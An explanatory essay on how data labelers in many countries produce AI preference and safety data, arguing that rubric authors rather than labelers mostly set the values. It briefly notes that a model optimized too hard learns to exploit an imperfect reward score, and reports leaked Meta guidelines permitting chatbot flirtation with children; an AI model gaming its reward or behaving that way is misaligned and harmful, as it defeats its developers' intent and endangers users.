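# Why globally distributed data labelers do not make AI value data culturally diverse

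## How people in many countries label AI training data

Data labelers judge, rank, write or classify text and images so that developers can train AI models on the results. They are also called raters, annotators or data workers. They live in Kenya, the Philippines, India, the United States and many other countries. Most work for outsourcing firms or online platforms rather than the companies whose models they help train.

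Much of this work, such as outlining pedestrians in street photographs, has nothing to do with values. But two kinds of data used to train chatbots are value data, to the extent that they teach a model what is good, bad or permitted. Preference data record which of two or more model answers a labeler judged better. Safety labels mark content as harmful or acceptable, usually by category, such as hate speech or violence. For both kinds, labelers normally follow a rubric, a set of written instructions, definitions, examples and priorities that determines which answer counts as right.

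Labelers live in many countries, but that alone does not mean that value data hold the values of many cultures, or that a model trained on them ends up with values that people everywhere share. Both also depend on what happens to the labelers' judgements between labeling and the end of training.

### From one judgement to a changed model

The best public description of that path dates from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, explains how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, turned GPT-3, which was trained to predict the next word of internet text, into InstructGPT, which follows requests. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Labelers first wrote good answers themselves, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then compared and ranked answers.

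In a hypothetical case, a user writes that her parents want her to turn down a job in another city, and asks what to do. The model produces two answers. Answer A tells her that the decision is hers and helps her weigh the job. Answer B suggests that she first look for an arrangement her parents can accept. A labeler in Manila reads both answers alongside the prompt. Following a rubric that OpenAI's researchers wrote, she puts helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data. She rates each answer from 1 to 7 and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gives harmful advice or expresses a moral judgment. Then she ranks B above A.

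The comparison that goes on to the next stage contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. It doesn't record why the labeler preferred that answer. She may have chosen it because she thinks grown children owe their parents a say, or because it was shorter and the rubric warns against rambling answers.

The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced a far larger number of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

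The comparisons then train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two scores predicts which answer a labeler would pick:

probability that the labeler picks B over A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of A − score of B))

The predicted chance is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when B scores one point higher, and about 88% when B scores two points higher. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary.

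From here on, the labeler has no part in the process. The model under training answers a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 from OpenAI's customers, in InstructGPT's case), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization shifts the model towards answers that score highly. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point, because a model optimized too hard for an imperfect score learns to exploit the imperfections. After training, a user in Oslo who asks about her own parents may get something closer to answer B, but only if many comparisons lean that way. How conflicting comparisons combine into a single score is a separate problem.

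### Safety labels and the Sama project

Safety labeling has fewer steps and involves no ranking. A labeler reads a passage and assigns it to a category, and the labeled passages are used to train a detector that recognizes similar text.

The best-known example comes from Kenya. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported for Time magazine on work that OpenAI outsourced to Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. He drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies and on interviews with four of the workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of snippets of text, many of them graphic descriptions of abuse, murder or torture. Around three dozen people in Kenya labeled them in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that the labels contributed to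 a tool for detecting toxic content, which it built into ChatGPT, and that the work also helped to remove toxic text from training data. The tool screened answers before users saw them, so the labels affected both what users saw and what models could learn.

The two companies and the workers disagree about the conditions. Workers reported handling 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Perrigo calculated take-home pay at about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. OpenAI agreed in its contracts to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. All four workers described lasting mental harm. Sama ended the project in February 2022, eight months early.

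Perrigo reports that junior labelers earned a commission for meeting targets that included accuracy, and that more senior quality analysts checked their work. Accuracy presupposes a right answer, and the individual labeler did not decide what that answer was, so the labels may not have reflected the labeler's own values.

In early March 2022, a labeler asked OpenAI's researchers whether she should label an explicit story as sexual violence. The story opens with a rape, but the victim's consent later becomes ambiguous. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. One query is weak evidence about a project of this size, but in this case a Kenyan labeler treated a hard moral question as one for the client to answer.

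### Who labeled for InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its preference data through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. This team is the best documented of any labeling team because Ouyang and colleagues sent its members a voluntary, anonymous survey and published the answers of the 19 who replied.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%; Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 5% each |
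| Highest education | Undergraduate degree 52.6%, master's degree 36.8%, high school 10.5% |
| Age | About 26% under 25, 47% between 25 and 34, 21% between 35 and 54, and 5% older than that |

These percentages may not represent the whole team. The nationality figures almost exactly match 18 answers, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, so "22% Filipino" probably means four people. More than half of the team did not reply, and there is no evidence that those who did were typical of the rest.

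The paper's text describes the labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which does not match the table well. Bangladesh is in South Asia, and Filipinos and Americans together make up only 39% of respondents. A likely explanation is that the survey's ethnicity question had no South Asian category. On that question, 52.6% of respondents chose "Southeast Asian", probably including some of the Bangladeshis.

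The 18 people included ten nationalities, but they were less varied in education and age. About nine in ten had a university degree, far above the share in the population of any country in the table, and nearly three quarters were under 35. The material they worked on was more than 96% English.

They had also passed a screening. OpenAI wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but it could not legally hire on demographic criteria, so it used other tests. It checked how often candidates agreed with its own researchers when flagging sensitive passages and ranking model answers. The researchers also graded candidates' written replies to delicate prompts on a seven-point scale, and asked them for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement on flags and on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for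 the written replies. This may be good quality control, but it means that OpenAI selected labelers from each country who already tended to agree with its researchers.

The data date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the table does not show who labels data for OpenAI or any other developer now.

### Vendors, platforms and experts in 2025 and 2026

A large and shifting market of intermediaries handles data labeling. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites figures from the Dutch research centre SOMO, which counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labeling and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them. Some of these companies, like Sama, are outsourcing firms that employ staff in offices. Others are crowdwork platforms, like Scale AI's Outlier, where independent contractors earn a fee per task. Contracts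 may pass through further subsidiaries in India or the Philippines. Amazon also offers labor as an add-on to its cloud services, so a business that rents computing from it can hire labelers through vendors Amazon recommends.

Sama's later history shows how quickly the distribution of labelling work can change. In January 2023 it announced that it would drop content moderation and all language work in favour of image data. By early 2026 its Nairobi staff were training Meta's AI systems, including those in its camera glasses, and in April Sama made more than 1,000 of them redundant after Meta gave notice. One worker told Arends that all the software they used was Meta's, apart from Sama's time tracking. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) describes something similar in content moderation, which is related work. When the contractor Cognizant gave up its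 moderation work for Meta in 2020, much of its Hyderabad workforce moved to another large subcontractor. In Ahmad's account, a new employer typically inherits the old methods of control. In both cases, an outsider could learn little about who designed the job from where the workers were based.

Kenya is still a centre of data labeling. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Kenyan workers remain the underpaid labor behind AI training and moderation, and covers the Data Labelers Association, which organises them. Across Africa, the employer is typically an intermediary, as *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes in its study of content moderation. Rich countries supply labelers too. The American union CWA and its partners surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, interviewed 15 in depth, and found them working under complex networks of contractors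 much like those abroad. AFP (2025) reported that almost 250 people in the United States lost their jobs at GlobalLogic, a subcontractor that helps train Google's Gemini, after several had complained about pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* opens with a man in Brighton, about to start a doctorate in literature, who answered an advertisement to train language models for a US company.

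He is an early example of a wider shift towards hiring educated specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes how platforms such as Mercor, Surge, DataAnnotation and Micro1 now recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to write difficult prompts and grade the answers. Applicants first have a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses their technical depth, pacing and enunciation. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. This screening could favour people who speak and reason much like the developer's own staff, wherever they live. That is conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that a workforce recruited worldwide resembles the world's population.

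People outside the companies mostly don't know which of these workers labeled data for which model. SOMO found that developers rarely disclose whether they do data work in-house or buy it from other firms, and Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, adds that they do not usually name those firms. Job listings for labelers often give a project's nickname but not the client, and many workers must sign an agreement not to talk about the task.

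The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores AI developers out of 100. One of its original indicators was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labor, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The overall score covers far more than labeling, so it is only indirect evidence about labeling practices. The average was 37 in October 2023 and 40 in the latest edition. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes the latest average as a significant fall from the year before. The 2023 and latest averages are not strictly comparable, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and companies. Developers who release their models' weights for download scored better in every area than those who do not, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation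 Model Transparency Index*, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which release weights, all scored in the bottom half.

Counts of data workers by country also combine very different jobs. India has become a global middleman for AI data, but Geo News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes workers who strap phones to their heads and film themselves slicing mangoes or folding towels so that robots can learn the movements. Any count of the countries behind AI would include these workers, even though they have not labeled anything as good or bad.

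### The inference in five premises

The step from labelers in many countries to universal values in a model is really several steps, and it helps to number them.

1. Labelers live in many countries.
2. People in different countries hold different values.
3. Labels record the labelers' values.
4. Training keeps what the labels record.
5. Values that survive this process are universal.

If the first three claims are true, value data is culturally diverse, and if the fourth is also true, that diversity passes into the model. The fifth is a different kind of claim, and it is ambiguous because a "universal" value can be one that people everywhere hold, one they could all accept, or one that is valid for them whether or not they accept it.

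Premise 1 is safe to accept for the industry as a whole, but the inference also requires that the labelers behind a particular model's value data come from many countries, and in more than token numbers. The evidence for InstructGPT is 19 survey replies, and for the models people use in 2026 there is usually no public breakdown of labelers by country.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) defend premises 3 and 4 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that the social, cultural and political perspectives of the people who give feedback may "significantly influence the model", and that too uniform a group produces a model geared to only some people's expectations. Each evaluator need not be balanced, on their view, because a better-balanced model can come from many people who each take a clear stance. They also accept something close to premise 2, though they stress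 differences of gender, class and ethnicity more than of country. They do not defend premise 5. As pluralists, they want differences to remain visible and expect a diverse group to catch errors that a uniform one would miss. They hope for answers that are more broadly acceptable, not universal. They also argue that developers must organise the diversity in the right way, and merely having labelers in many countries does not meet that condition.

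Vendors and policy writers tend to discuss this workforce in terms of poverty, economic growth and working conditions, rather than whether labelers' values shape the models. Sama advertises itself as an "ethical AI" company and claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Scale AI commissioned a study from Oxford Economics which, according to The National's *An Oxford Economics report* (2025), calls data annotators a "key enabler of AI growth". Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* is about psychological harm, unpaid overtime and how subcontracting obstructs accountability. Koebler's article is about underpaid labor, although the slogan in its title could be read as a claim that African minds shape the models. When Perrigo asked OpenAI about the Kenyan project, a spokesperson answered that the company's mission is to build AI that "benefits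 all of humanity". That promise is about who gains from the technology, and OpenAI could keep it without its models adopting any values from Kenyan labelers.

Among developers, Ouyang and colleagues come closest to addressing the full argument, but they stop well short of its conclusion. They accept a cautious version of premise 3, that some labeling tasks rest on value judgments that a contractor's beliefs, cultural background and personal history may affect. They also accept a version of premise 4, that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a particular group. But they describe that group as "mostly our labelers and researchers", expressly in contrast to any broader notion of human values, and they consider it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences at once. Neither they nor González Barman and colleagues assert all five premises. A reader can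 easily assemble the full argument from a list of labelers' countries, but each premise needs its own evidence.

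## The normative source: who decides what counts as a good answer

Premise 3, that labels record the labelers' values, holds only if the labelers decide which labels are correct. A labeler can also do the job well by working out what somebody else would want. That person or body is then the normative source of the labels, the one whose standard decides which label is correct, including in cases the rubric leaves unclear.

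Unclear cases matter because no rubric covers every case. The Kenyan labeler who asked OpenAI how to classify an explicit story had found one that her rubric didn't settle. If OpenAI had left the question to her judgement, she would have been the normative source for that one label.

The normative source is easy to confuse with a labeler's location, nationality, employer or culture. Suppose a Bangladeshi nurse who lives in Manila rates medical answers for an American outsourcing firm whose client is a developer in Paris. Her culture is harder to state than the other three, because she picked it up from her family, her religion, her profession and two countries. If the developer wrote the rubric and answers her questions about it, the normative source is in Paris. It stays there if she moves back to Dhaka or if another outsourcing firm takes over the contract. If the developer instead drops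 the rubric and asks her to choose the answer she would give a patient herself, she becomes the normative source, although her location, nationality and employer are the same.

### A translator, a court clerk and a referee

People in older jobs, such as court translators, also work to standards set by someone else. A translator who turns a witness statement from Arabic into Spanish for a court in Madrid may think the witness is lying, but she must keep that opinion out of the Spanish text. The court decides how literal the translation has to be and can reject one that strays from the original. Another translator would still choose different words, so a colleague might recognise her work, but she doesn't set the standard for it.

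A court clerk stamps appeals as on time or late. Even if he thinks a 30-day limit is cruel to people who can't afford a lawyer, he stamps an appeal that arrives on day 31 as late. If the thirtieth day falls on a local holiday and the rules don't cover that, he asks a judge. Someone who studied ten thousand stamps from clerks in fifty towns could learn a lot about the deadline but almost nothing about what people in those towns think of it.

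A Brazilian referee at a match in Qatar applies laws that the International Football Association Board wrote. His decisions about the facts of play are final, but the crowd can still say that he got one wrong, and so can he after watching the replay. That makes sense only if the standard lies outside him. Many InstructGPT labelers were in a similar position. OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so a label could stand even if it was a mistake.

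Football's laws also leave some matters to the referee's opinion, and on those matters the referee is partly the source of the standard being applied. Labelers have the same freedom when a rubric leaves a decision to their best judgement. One set of labels can therefore have more than one normative source.

### The exchange test

Whoever wrote the rubric is a good first guess at the normative source. But labelers may ignore the rubric, or agree with it so fully that they would give the same labels without it. An exchange test helps tell these cases apart. It replaces the labelers and the rubric one at a time, holding the other fixed, and compares how many labels change.

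Suppose teams in Nairobi and Warsaw mark the same 100 chatbot answers about health as acceptable or unacceptable. Rubric 1 forbids all medical advice, while Rubric 2 allows the kind of general advice that a pharmacist gives over the counter.

| Comparison | Labels that differ, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nairobi team under rubric 1, and the same team again a week later | 6 |
| Nairobi team and Warsaw team, both under rubric 1 | 9 |
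| Nairobi team under rubric 1 and under rubric 2 | 41 |

Labelers don't give exactly the same labels every time, so the first row measures noise. Changing the team changes three more labels than noise does, and changing the rubric changes 35 more. On these numbers, the rubric's author is the normative source for most of the labels open to dispute, and teams on two continents supply nearly the same data.

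Changing the labelers may have little effect because the rubric overrode a real difference between the teams, or because the teams didn't differ in the first place. To find out which, both teams can judge the answers again without a rubric and report only what they think. If they now differ on 30 answers, the rubric was suppressing a disagreement, whereas if they differ on only seven, they agree about health advice.

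The result also depends on how much the two rubrics or the two teams differ. Swapping rubrics that differ only in punctuation won't change the labels, and swapping two teams of recent graduates who passed the same screening test may not change them much either. The choice of items matters too. Almost any team prefers a clear summary to a garbled one, so a test made up of such comparisons would make labelers look interchangeable without testing any contested values.

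Ouyang and colleagues ran something like the first half of this test on InstructGPT. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the comparisons from four of them, and checked how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% correctly, against 72.4% for labelers whose comparisons were in the training data. Guessing would get 50%, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing when predicting the choices of new people. OpenAI also hired new labelers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original team did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3%, against 72.6%).

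Labelers were largely interchangeable, as one would expect if the rubric mostly determined their judgements. But the researchers did not vary the rubric in this experiment or report results by country. Moral differences also had little chance to show, because only 1.1% of the prompts behind the training comparisons asked for a moral judgement. The result could therefore reflect a strong rubric or the labelers' shared preference for clear and accurate answers.

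### Three choices in the InstructGPT instructions

Ouyang and colleagues answer the question more directly in a section of the paper headed "Who are we aligning to?" They first name the labelers, and add that the instructions, the people giving them and the setting of a paid job all influenced the labelers' preferences. They then write that they were also aligning the model to their own preferences, and by proxy to those of OpenAI, because they wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They controlled the ordinary cases through the instructions and the unclear ones through the chat room, which makes them a normative source in the full sense of the definition.

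Ouyang and colleagues also name OpenAI's customers, whose prompts determined what the labelers saw. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. Unlike the researchers, customers had no say over which answers labelers should rank higher. A company that sent in thousands of requests for marketing copy would give the model more training on marketing copy, but would not decide which version was better. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

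OpenAI's labelers seem to have known what the researchers expected of them. All 19 who answered the company's survey agreed that the instructions made the task clear, and more than half agreed strongly. Three parts of those instructions involved value choices that the labelers did not make.

One was a yes-or-no question on the labeling form: whether an answer "denigrates a protected class". "Protected class" is a term from American anti-discrimination law for the groups that statutes protect. How closely the rubric followed that law is uncertain, because the paper doesn't list the classes and its longer guidance on harm uses the looser phrase "certain groups". OpenAI's *U.S. Employee and Contractor Privacy Policy*, a staff document unrelated to labeling, shows what the company includes under a similar phrase. Its American list includes race, religion, sex, disability, veteran status, and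 age from 40 upwards, which is the threshold in the federal law against age discrimination. For staff in Canada, the list varies by province and may include political belief.

A labeler in Chennai might think first of caste, which India's constitution includes in its list of prohibited grounds for discrimination but the American list does not. When she reads an insult about someone's caste, she can tick the box because caste seems to her a clear case or because it resembles ancestry or race. She can also leave the box blank because nobody mentioned caste. If she asks in the chat room, an OpenAI researcher decides whether to tick it.

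American legal categories appear in rules for AI safety. The harassment policy in LangWatch's *Llama Guard*, documentation for a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, lists "Age (40+)" among its protected characteristics. Read literally, that entry would not cover mocking a 25-year-old for being young, although the policy offers its list only as examples. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI's 2023 guidelines likewise required ChatGPT to decline content that promotes hate "based on a protected characteristic". In the same week, OpenAI admitted that its fine-tuning sometimes "falls short of our intent". The company was judging the result of the labeling by its own intent, as a normative source would.

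The researchers also chose how to define harm. In the instructions for their final evaluations, they defined harmless answers as those that cause no physical, psychological or social harm to people, no damage to property or the environment, and no harm to institutions or resources that human wellbeing depends on. Their examples include treating others with kindness and respect, leaving out sexual or violent content unless the user asks for it, and not promoting illegal activity. Some of these favor one moral view over another, so a labeler who thinks a sexual story is wrong even when the user asks for it has to set that view aside. The example about illegal activity does not specify whose law applies, which matters if a user asks how to meet a same-sex partner in a country that punishes same-sex relationships.

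Other parts of the instructions leave room for labelers' own values. In the hypothetical case of the woman whose parents want her to turn down a job, a labeler in Manila could rank the conciliatory answer higher because she regards the family as an institution that human wellbeing depends on, and nothing in the instructions contradicts her. For borderline cases, the researchers told labelers to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. This lets labelers apply their own preferences, though only their preferences as customers. To account for users outside the United States, the researchers also told labelers not to assume that "football" means the American game or that "the president" means the American one. This advice is about what words refer to and doesn't address what people in different countries consider right.

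The researchers first asked labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped that question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text, and asked instead about narrower matters such as sexual content, violent content and protected classes. So they also decided which of the labelers' moral reactions to record.

The third choice was the order of priorities. The researchers put helpfulness first in the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks when labelers judged the finished models. An answer could still win on helpfulness if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something with high stakes, such as medicine, therapy or a loan application. Ouyang and colleagues explain that truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about", and that they trained for helpfulness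 because the alternative involved difficult design decisions, which they left for later work.

For example, a user might ask how to read his girlfriend's messages without her noticing. Answer A gives working steps, and answer B declines. A labeler would rank A first under the training instructions and B first under the evaluation instructions, perhaps a few weeks later, even if her own views had not changed. This illustrates the second half of the exchange test, although OpenAI did not publish a comparison of labels for the same answers under both sets of instructions. Anyone who inferred the labelers' morals from the training data would conclude that they cared more about helping the user than about protecting the girlfriend.

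An instruction to labelers may have affected how InstructGPT answers questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball. The researchers had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about what one does not know. They suspect that labelers therefore favoured answers that hedged and that the reward model learned this preference, but they did not test the explanation. If they are right, the hedging came from the instructions, even though it could be mistaken for the caution of labelers from a dozen countries.

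### Guidelines at Surge AI and Meta

Unusually, OpenAI chose to publish parts of the InstructGPT instructions. Most of what outsiders know about other rubrics comes from accidents and leaks. In July 2025, Sam Blum reported in Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* that the labeling company Surge AI had left an 83-page document of safety guidelines open to anyone with the link. Surge recruits contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, and counts Google and OpenAI among its clients.

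Surge took the document down after Inc. contacted it, and said the document was several years old and purely for internal research. But the document was last updated in July 2024, only a year earlier, and it addresses data workers directly. Inc. does not link it to a particular client, so its effect on any commercial model is unknown. Futurism's retelling mentions Anthropic's Claude, but only as an example of the models that Surge's contractors help train.

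The guidelines draw fine distinctions between similar requests:

| The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|
| An essay claiming that gay people all want to push a "gay agenda" | A request for a good joke about gay people, if the joke is not insulting |
| "How do I break into an office building?" | "How do people break into office buildings?", at a general level |
| Instructions for making a 3D gun | Questions about how guns are manufactured and how kinds of guns compare |

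These lines may be sensible, but a thoughtful person could draw them elsewhere. A labeler has to accept the joke even if they find any joke about gay people demeaning, and reject the essay even if they see nothing wrong with it. The chatbot also may not encourage illegal behaviour, a term that Futurism calls vague because laws differ from country to country. The guidelines never allow medical advice, and the chatbot should send the user to a professional instead. This rule suits users with a doctor nearby better than those who live a day's journey from the nearest clinic.

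According to the introduction, most of the recent changes let chatbots do more than before. It says that contractors who mark something as unsafe although they personally think it is fine "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". Surge therefore referred labelers to their own opinions as a check against being too strict. The lines that Inc. quotes contain no matching advice for contractors who think an answer is wrong although the rules permit it. Following Surge's advice would pull labelers from both more conservative and more liberal countries towards the permissive reading of the rules.

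Some of the guidelines' values are less obvious because they concern what counts as a safety issue. Contractors had to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher in Paris who studies digital labor, told Inc. that this omission shows a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking built into the model. Whether or not he is right, a contractor who considers AI takeover the most serious danger would have to give it the same label as one who considers it nonsense.

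A vendor may write the standard instead of the developer. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* relays a Business Insider report about a spreadsheet from the vendor Surge, which listed the websites its workers could and could not use while improving Claude. They could use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, but not The New York Times or Reddit. Anthropic said that Surge had created the spreadsheet without its involvement. If that is right, the vendor, rather than Anthropic or the labelers, decided which publications a good answer could rely on.

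Vendors and clients can also decide together what counts as a good answer. *Writing great instructions*, from the labeling platform Mercor, recommends a procedure for edge cases much like OpenAI's chat room. Labelers enter unclear cases in a spreadsheet, and project leaders at the vendor and the client discuss them and return a ruling. A labeler can influence which questions the leaders consider, and a good question may even change the instructions for everyone, but the leaders decide the answer.

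According to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, Surge's paid experts in particular fields wrote rubrics as well as applying them. An Indian lawyer who writes the scorecard for legal answers is a normative source for those answers, even if the platform treats her as one more contractor. So the normative source is not always at the developer's headquarters. Identifying it for a given set of labels means finding out who wrote the rules and who decides the exceptions.

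At Meta, quite senior staff were behind the standards for chatbot answers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, summarises a Reuters investigation of a leaked document of more than 200 pages, which set out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour. Marketing AI Institute's *Meta's AI Policy Just Crossed a Line* reports that Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved it. The document allowed chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversation and to produce racist pseudoscience, as long as they avoided certain language or added a disclaimer. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it was revising the guidelines.

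Most people in nearly every country would probably disapprove of a chatbot flirting with a child. But a contractor who followed these standards would have had to accept it, whether she worked in Nairobi, Manila or Ohio. A team drawn from every country could apply standards like these and produce labels that reflect the values of almost none of its members.

### How clients' categories reach labelers

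Rubrics record what clients ask for, and fieldwork shows how labelers receive it. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two image-labeling companies, one in Buenos Aires and the other in Sofia. They found that the categories came from people above the labelers, especially clients, and that the companies largely took these categories for granted as a technical matter. Earlier research had mostly attributed biased labels to the labelers' own subjectivity.

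For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada studied three online platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They analysed 210 instruction documents, conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients, and observed the work. They concluded that the instructions reproduced the clients' view of the world, and that workers who badly needed the income tended to comply.

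Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan reached a similar conclusion in India. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), they interviewed 25 labelers, 10 industry experts and 12 people who build machine-learning systems. In their account, the priorities and values of clients and managers dictated the labelers' work.

The findings of these studies are consistent across four countries and several kinds of company, so they are unlikely to reflect the practices of just one bad employer. They are limited as evidence about value data, however, because much of the work they cover is unlike ranking a chatbot's answers. The researchers also did not run exchange tests, so the interviews can't show how many labels would have changed under another rubric.

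Joan Kinyua, a former data worker in Nairobi and the founding president of the Data Labelers Association, gives an example more closely related to values. In *AISW #105*, her interviewer, Karen, asked whether any of her tasks had clashed with Kenyan ways of thinking. Kinyua replied in general terms that tasks sometimes came with assumptions that did not match the local context, but labelers had to follow the instructions strictly anyway. She mentioned photos and videos of protests, which a task might frame as signs that a country is unsafe. Kenyans may instead see people acting on legitimate grievances. If the only relevant category is insecurity, a Kenyan labeler who applies it correctly produces a label that omits what she knows about the event.

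In the same interview, Kinyua describes a different task, in which she wrote prompts in Kiswahili for a language model, reviewed its responses and selected the one that fitted best. She says the model relied heavily on her judgement and her understanding of context. Perhaps the instructions were looser, or the client had few people who could check her Kiswahili. The same labeler in the same city seems to have had little say in some tasks and a good deal in another. Kinyua is an advocate who wants the public to recognise labelers' contribution, and her account covers her own experience, so it can't show which kind of task is more common.

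This also helps show where the disagreement with González Barman and colleagues lies. They hold that the make-up of the feedback group shapes the model. Their example is a system that writes stories, which people score for qualities such as creativity, coherence and emotional impact. Nobody tells the evaluators what counts as moving, so they judge by their own taste, and a different group could well produce a model that writes different stories. In a task like Surge's, where the guidelines already specify which question about burglary deserves an answer, changing the group ought to matter much less.

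### AI feedback: written principles without a labeler

A developer can remove the labelers and keep the same standard for a good answer. OpenAI intended its *Model Spec* (2024), a description of how its models should behave, as guidelines for the researchers and labelers who create data for RLHF, and based parts of it on documentation it already used for that purpose. OpenAI also said that it was working on ways for models to learn from the Model Spec directly. A developer can thus give the same rules to a contractor in Manila one year and to a computer program the next. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a method in which a model that is given the safety rules grades another model's answers.

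The AI company Anthropic introduced a method of this kind in 2022. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes two stages. In the first, a model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers against a written principle, and rewrites them. The developers then train it on the rewritten versions. In the second, the model produces pairs of answers. A feedback model reads the request, both answers and one principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, and estimates how likely each answer is to be the better one. The developers use these estimates, instead of labelers' choices, to train a reward model. Humans still compared answers for helpfulness, but none judged which answers were harmless.

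No labeler made those harmlessness comparisons, but they still reflect a standard, which comes mainly from whoever chose the principles. The list of principles that Anthropic published in 2023 drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer constitution, which it says Claude uses to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. A developer could also change the normative source without hiring any labelers, by asking the public or experts from many countries to write the principles.

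Several of the 2023 principles asked the model to pick the answer less likely to offend a non-Western audience. This put a concern for other cultures into the data, but Anthropic chose to include that concern. The model's guesses about what would offend such an audience then determined how the concern applied in each case, without anyone from that audience having to agree.

The exchange test also works when a feedback model replaces the labeler. If a developer keeps the principles but swaps in a feedback model trained on different texts, some labels will probably change, because "harmful" is open to interpretation and the two models may apply it differently. The definition doesn't clearly identify a source for those labels, since the principles don't settle them and the model is not a person or body with its own standard to answer for. One reasonable view is that the developer becomes the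 source when it checks such labels and keeps them, while the labels it never checks reflect patterns in the training text that nobody chose as a standard.

AI feedback shows that value data can reflect a detailed moral standard without any human labelers, so a list of the labelers' countries is never enough to identify whose standard it is. If a developer replaced a team in Nairobi with a model that followed the same rubric, and nearly all the labels stayed the same, that would be a good reason to think the team had been passing on the rubric's standard.

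Human labelers may do more than the feedback model does. They know things about their own countries that the rubric's author doesn't. They also misread instructions, get tired, argue in chat rooms and sometimes quietly mark what they believe instead of following the rubric. The documents show only what developers and vendors told labelers to do, so experiments are needed to find out how often their ratings reflect their own views despite the rubric.

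## Labeler discretion: how much personal judgement survives the instructions

A developer can ask a labeler what she thinks of a text, or ask her to classify it by a given standard. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive labeling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive labeling, people give their own judgement. If ten labelers split six to four over whether a joke is hateful, the developer learns something about the labelers. In prescriptive labeling, people apply the standard regardless of their own views, so the same split means that someone misread the guidelines or that the guidelines need work.

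Premise 3, that labels record the labelers' values, is almost true by definition for descriptive labels, provided that people answer honestly. For prescriptive labels, it is true only to the extent that the labelers' personal judgement still affects the labels despite the instructions.

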